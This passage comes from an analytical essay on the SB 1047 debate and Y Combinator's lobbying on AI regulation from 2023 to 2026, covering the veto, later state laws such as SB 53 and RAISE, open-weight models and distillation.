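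Several critics therefore predicted that the bill would deter open-source AI rather than prohibit it outright, as Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* did. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model but predicted that those near the frontier would gradually be phased out. This argument is stronger than the founders' claim of a "de facto ban", and the effect it described could have come soon. Training Llama 3.1-405B had already taken more than 3 × 10^25 operations, so Meta's next large open model might well have been covered.

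The bill's supporters had a good answer for the most dangerous cases. If a model without its safeguards could help someone kill large numbers of people, its developer has a reason not to publish it, because it can never be recalled. The bill was meant to stop such releases. It did not demand certainty, either before or after the August change to reasonable care. Its real drawback was its effect on models that were probably safe but whose developers could not be confident of proving it to a court. A cautious legal department would have advised keeping those weights private, and startups that relied on free models would have lost them even though no regulator had found a danger.

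The bill placed no duties on open-source models below its thresholds, and Anthropic's 2026 figures suggest that such models could become far more capable than either side assumed in 2024. A developer as efficient as Anthropic could have released the weights of a model close to the frontier without having to meet any of the bill's requirements, even the one for a safety protocol. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, so other developers might have needed more computing power to reach that level.

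## How Y Combinator became an organised lobbyist on AI, 2023 to 2026

### Before the letter

In 2015, nine years before the letter against SB 1047, YC president Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, wrote on his personal blog that every government should regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence". *Machine intelligence, part 2* proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, companies might have to work on computers cut off from any network, or let outsiders review parts of their code. The post said the United States would need a new agency for this. SB 1047 had rough equivalents of several of these measures. Altman also doubted that "a little bit of regulation" would cost American companies their lead over other countries, while YC's founders later predicted that a state law would drive AI work out of California.

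This post is limited evidence of YC's position on AI regulation. VentureBeat named YC in its headline, *Why Y Combinator’s Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation*, but Altman did not claim to speak for YC, and he was writing about machines that were "probably still decades away". Two YC colleagues, Paul Buchheit and Geoff Ralston, read drafts, but that does not mean they endorsed them. Altman left YC in 2019 and by 2024 was ridiculing SB 1047, according to Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe*.

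YC took few political positions before Garry Tan became its president in 2023. When Silicon Valley Bank failed that March, Tan started a petition, *Urgent*, asking regulators to protect the bank's depositors, many of them startups. More than 5,000 chief executives and founders signed it. *Urgent* also asked Congress for stronger oversight of regional banks, so YC was willing to ask for regulation when it protected startups.

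In October 2023, YC hired Luther Lowe, who had spent years attacking Google as a monopoly on behalf of the review site Yelp. According to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy*, Lowe expected to work on hiring (immigration and noncompete agreements), access to markets (including antitrust), and AI. He said his job was to represent both startups and YC.

On 22 May 2024, a month before the letter, Tan told the Economic Club of Washington that AI regulation was "likely necessary" and that AI probably carried risks of bioterrorism and cyberattacks, two of the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address. Tan praised the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary guidance, and large parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. But Tan found some California bills "very concerning", including ones from San Francisco, and feared that laws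 against a "sci-fi concern" would leave a few companies with a monopoly.

The order Tan praised used the same threshold of 10^26 operations that YC's founders attacked a month later. Tan could consistently prefer the order, because it mainly required developers to report to the federal government, while SB 1047 could have prohibited a model's release. But that difference is only a reason to object to the bill's duties, since the threshold was the same in both.

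### "Little Tech" and YC's interests

Bloomberg credits Tan with popularizing "Little Tech" as a name for startups. *Why YC went to DC* (Tan, 2024), published on 3 June, lists what YC had asked officials for on startups' behalf: policies that favor open-source models, rules to stop the largest firms from favoring their own products, and a complete ban on noncompete agreements.

These requests explain how YC could side with antitrust regulators and still oppose SB 1047. A startup that builds its product on another company's model can be hurt if that company raises its price or launches a competing product. Antitrust enforcement limits what the company can do, and open models give the startup an alternative. The startup would lose that alternative if a safety law made companies stop releasing open models. Tan therefore saw strong antitrust enforcement and light regulation of open models as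 two ways to prevent the same concentration of power.

Tan's claim about who wanted regulation was weak. He warned lawmakers not to "cave to Big Tech lobbying" by closing off AI development, but The Markup reported that Meta and Google both opposed SB 1047. Meta's opposition fits his theory well enough, since Meta released open models that startups used, but Google's doesn't. Not every startup agreed with YC, either. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* records that the bill's sponsors listed Imbue, Magic and Notion among its supporters, though YC's letter had about 140 signatories.

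Another criticism is that the term makes investors' interests sound like those of founders. Investors in startups often make money when Google, Meta or Amazon buys one, so they have reasons both to fear these companies and to want them to stay rich. Lowe told Axios that many venture capitalists were reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them", but denied that this created a conflict at YC. Lowe said that even a founder who wants to sell is better off with five possible buyers than one. That is a good answer for founders, and having more buyers also helps investors get a better price.

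Tan told the Economic Club that 10,000 companies worth a billion dollars each would be better than ten worth a trillion each. Both add up to $10 trillion. Tan may well be right that an economy with more, smaller companies would be healthier, but YC would also do better in it. YC makes its money from small stakes in very young companies and funds about 500 of them a year, so it would probably own part of many of the 10,000 and perhaps none of the ten.

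YC also had an interest in a large developer. According to OpenAI's published account of its structure, a YC fund made a small investment in the company before Altman worked there full-time. Anything that raised OpenAI's costs would therefore also hurt YC, though YC had a much larger interest in the startups that use AI models.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Lowe described the June letter to Politico as a "grassroots letter" that "bubbled up from our community of founders". Bloomberg reported, however, that Lowe went through the list of YC companies and asked those the bill might affect to tell the Assembly Judiciary Committee that they opposed it. Bloomberg does not say whether these requests produced the letter or came after it. The founders who signed the letter may have sincerely agreed with it even if Lowe organized it. But a professional advocate choosing the companies, the committee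 and the message is ordinary lobbying. Lowe knew how this differed from grassroots support, having complained to Axios in 2023 that some Washington groups claiming to represent startups were only imitating it.

On 25 July, YC held an event at its San Francisco headquarters. Lowe invited every AI founder living in Wiener's district, and more than 100 people came. Bloomberg says they came to "lambast" the bill, but the San Francisco Chronicle's report, republished as GovTech's *Will California’s Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, describes a more open discussion. Wiener spoke, took questions and said further amendments were possible, including some that Anthropic had just proposed. One founder, Jeremy Nixon, asked whether the bill would keep models off the market, as had happened in the European Union. Wiener thought it would not, because the bill was much narrower than the European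 law. Tan said afterwards that the talk had not changed his mind.

The most prominent guest was Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) emphasised YC's argument that open models cut startups' costs and protect them from sudden price rises. But Khan warned that criminals were already using open models to commit fraud with cloned voices and to make sexual images of people without their consent. "This isn't speculation," Khan said. Seven weeks earlier, Tan had written that safety concerns about open-source technology had "so far proven to be overblown". Khan's examples were far less serious than SB 1047's critical harms, so they don't support the case for the bill. Khan was a powerful ally for YC on competition, but declined to comment when asked directly about the bill.

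Lowe then wrote a memo about the discussion and circulated it in Sacramento. It described most of the founders present as Wiener's constituents, running startups "directly impacted by the proposed legislation". As constituents, they had a good claim to Wiener's attention, but "directly" was misleading because hardly any of them were likely to have a covered model.

The Assembly still passed the bill in August, with 31 of its 80 members voting no or abstaining. Lowe urged Tan to write to Governor Newsom, and on 26 September Tan asked for a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill three days later.

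Some of what Tan did in these years was personal, not YC's work. Fortune (2024) reported that he had written a dismissive post about effective altruism, a movement with ties to some of the bill's backers. Tan told the Economic Club that he had spent less than $300,000 on politics in San Francisco, where voters had recalled a district attorney and three school board members. He also endorsed Kamala Harris for president in the fall of 2024. His political group, Garry's List, is separate from YC. None of this is evidence of YC's position on AI, although a politician meeting YC's chief executive might not separate his personal politics from the company's.

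### The veto

Bloomberg reported that Newsom's explanation for the veto included many of the concerns founders had raised at the July event, such as the bill's lack of flexibility. Lowe said, "I like to think we had a big impact on that". Newsom's (2024) veto message provides only limited support for this claim when compared with the objections in the June letter.

| The founders' objection | What Newsom wrote |
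|---|---|
| The bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse | Nothing on developers' liability, though "bad actors" should face severe consequences |
| The amount of computing is a poor measure of risk, and a fixed threshold would soon be outdated | Rules should keep pace with the technology, and smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones |
| Vague terms could bring in ordinary software | The bill set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system |
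| Companies would leave California | The bill might hold back innovation, but nothing on companies leaving |
| The kill switch could amount to a ban on open-source AI | Nothing on either subject |
| Developers could go to jail for perjury | Nothing, and Wiener had by then removed the penalty |

Newsom's objections came closest to the founders' on the bill's threshold, but their reasons differed. The founders feared that the bill would cover too much. Newsom thought that covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", which is an argument for regulating some smaller ones too. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. A law that addressed that complaint would have been much more likely than SB 1047 to affect the healthcare and finance startups on YC's letter.

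Newsom also rejected the case for leaving AI unregulated. He wrote in his veto message that safety protocols "must be adopted", that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that the state might have to act without Congress.

Newsom did not have to list every reason for his veto, so YC may have influenced him in ways his message does not show. Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who followed the bill closely, told Bloomberg that YC's campaign was "particularly influential" because lawmakers were not used to hearing from a whole community of startups. Her account is better evidence than Lowe's own estimate. Andrew Ng, who had spoken against the bill at YC's event, credited Tan with organizing YC against it in *A victory for innovation and open source*, but he also credited others, including investors, academics and the head of an open-source company.

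Many of the other opponents had also reached Newsom before YC did. By 28 August, a group of trade associations and think tanks had asked him for a veto (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024), and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation already opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote on 6 September and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) on 12 September. YC probably helped by making the opposition look like more than a few rich companies protecting themselves. But Newsom could easily have vetoed the bill without YC's help, and the legislators whom YC had lobbied since June passed it anyway.

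### State laws after the veto

In April 2025, YC joined a standing lobbying organization, the American Innovators Network (AIN), whose other founding partners were a16z and the technology companies Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. Its executive director, Vanessa Day, had advised the former Republican House Speaker Paul Ryan. Axios reported that the group would register to lobby and work on both state and federal policy. Lowe said that "six or so huge companies" should not dictate policy, but AIN's launch statement contained none of the specific antitrust measures that Tan had taken to Washington a year earlier. It referred more generally to competition, a level playing field and winning the AI race with China.

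That summer, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a temporary pause on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. The American Innovators Network backed Cruz in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* and promised to mobilize supporters in all 50 states. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the bill.

The best argument for the pause is that a company with five employees cannot follow 50 sets of rules, while Google can hire lawyers for each. This is a serious problem where states regulate ordinary uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The argument is much weaker against laws that apply only to developers of the largest models, since most startups would have nothing to comply with. AIN called the patchwork of state laws "a complete barrier to entry for startups", which is hard to believe when YC alone was funding hundreds of AI startups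 a year.

By then AIN's partners included Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale AI that June for more than $14 billion, so "Little Tech" no longer described all of AIN's partners well.

New York was considering a law of this narrower kind, the RAISE Act. It would have required large developers to write safety protocols for their most advanced models and penalised those that failed to comply. AIN sent legislators a memo opposing RAISE and two other AI bills, and planned to spend at least six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. The memo warned that teachers, domestic violence services and students could face rules meant for companies like OpenAI. Because the memo treated the three bills together, this warning seemed to apply to RAISE,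 which covered only large developers.

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored one of the other bills, replied that the industry had yet to support a single bill "in a substantive way". RAISE's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, pointed out that some of the people investing the most in AI had also funded Donald Trump's campaign. That applies to a16z's founders, who both donated to Trump, but not to Tan. YC shares responsibility for the coalition it joined, though that does not mean it planned the New York campaign. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's new law.

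The California law was SB 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. The main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

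SB 53 dropped much of what YC's founders had disliked. It has no shutdown requirement or sworn certification, and it does not let the state sue for damages after a catastrophe. Its revenue test also protects young companies better than SB 1047's cost test did, because a startup can raise $1 billion and spend $150 million of it on training without having any revenue. YC does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. It had much less reason to oppose SB 53 than SB 1047, but its coalition had just asked Congress to suspend state AI laws of every kind, so its silence is weak evidence of support.

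### Open-weight models and distillation in 2026

By 2026, the dispute over open models had moved to Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models (usually called open-source models in the SB 1047 debate), according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), while startups and researchers defended the models. The leading developers of closed models were asking for scrutiny of their open competitors, which was much closer to the situation Tan had described in 2024 than SB 1047 had been.

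On 24 July 2026, YC and AIN signed a public letter defending open-weight models. In the version published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argued that American leadership depends on spreading AI through every part of the economy rather than on having the single best model. This time the signatories went beyond Little Tech. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among them, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft led the effort and that Amazon and, later, OpenAI also signed. YC had always objected to Big Tech's control over startups, so it could sign with these companies when they wanted open models. But its claim to speak for startups against large companies became less useful for predicting who would be on which side.

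Tan went further in September, in remarks about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic and OpenAI had accused Chinese companies of doing this to their models, and US security agencies had just issued a warning about it. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reproduces the remarks, which Tan made to CNBC and TechCrunch. Asked what the government should do, Tan told CNBC, "I would do nothing", and suggested that smaller American developers should be free to distill as well. Tan's position was that a paying customer should be able to train a model on the answers it has bought, regardless of the seller's terms of service. Tan did not defend using stolen accounts.

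Tan's argument was partly about fairness, since the leading developers had trained their own models on other people's work without asking. But developers will stop paying to train new frontier models if competitors can cheaply copy most of the models' abilities a few months later. Tan accepted this, saying that frontier models should keep enough of a price advantage for their developers to stay in business, and that regulators should balance this against letting competitors copy the models, which Tan called "a tightrope".

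Despite saying "I would do nothing", Tan wanted the government to help establish that companies cannot use their terms of service to restrict the use of what their models produce. His reason was the same as in 2024, when he told the Economic Club that the thought of a few dominant models gave him "nightmares". He now described the "nightmare scenario" as a single company coming to dominate the technology. Unrestricted distillation would probably hurt OpenAI, in which a YC fund had invested, and help the hundreds of startups that YC funds each year.
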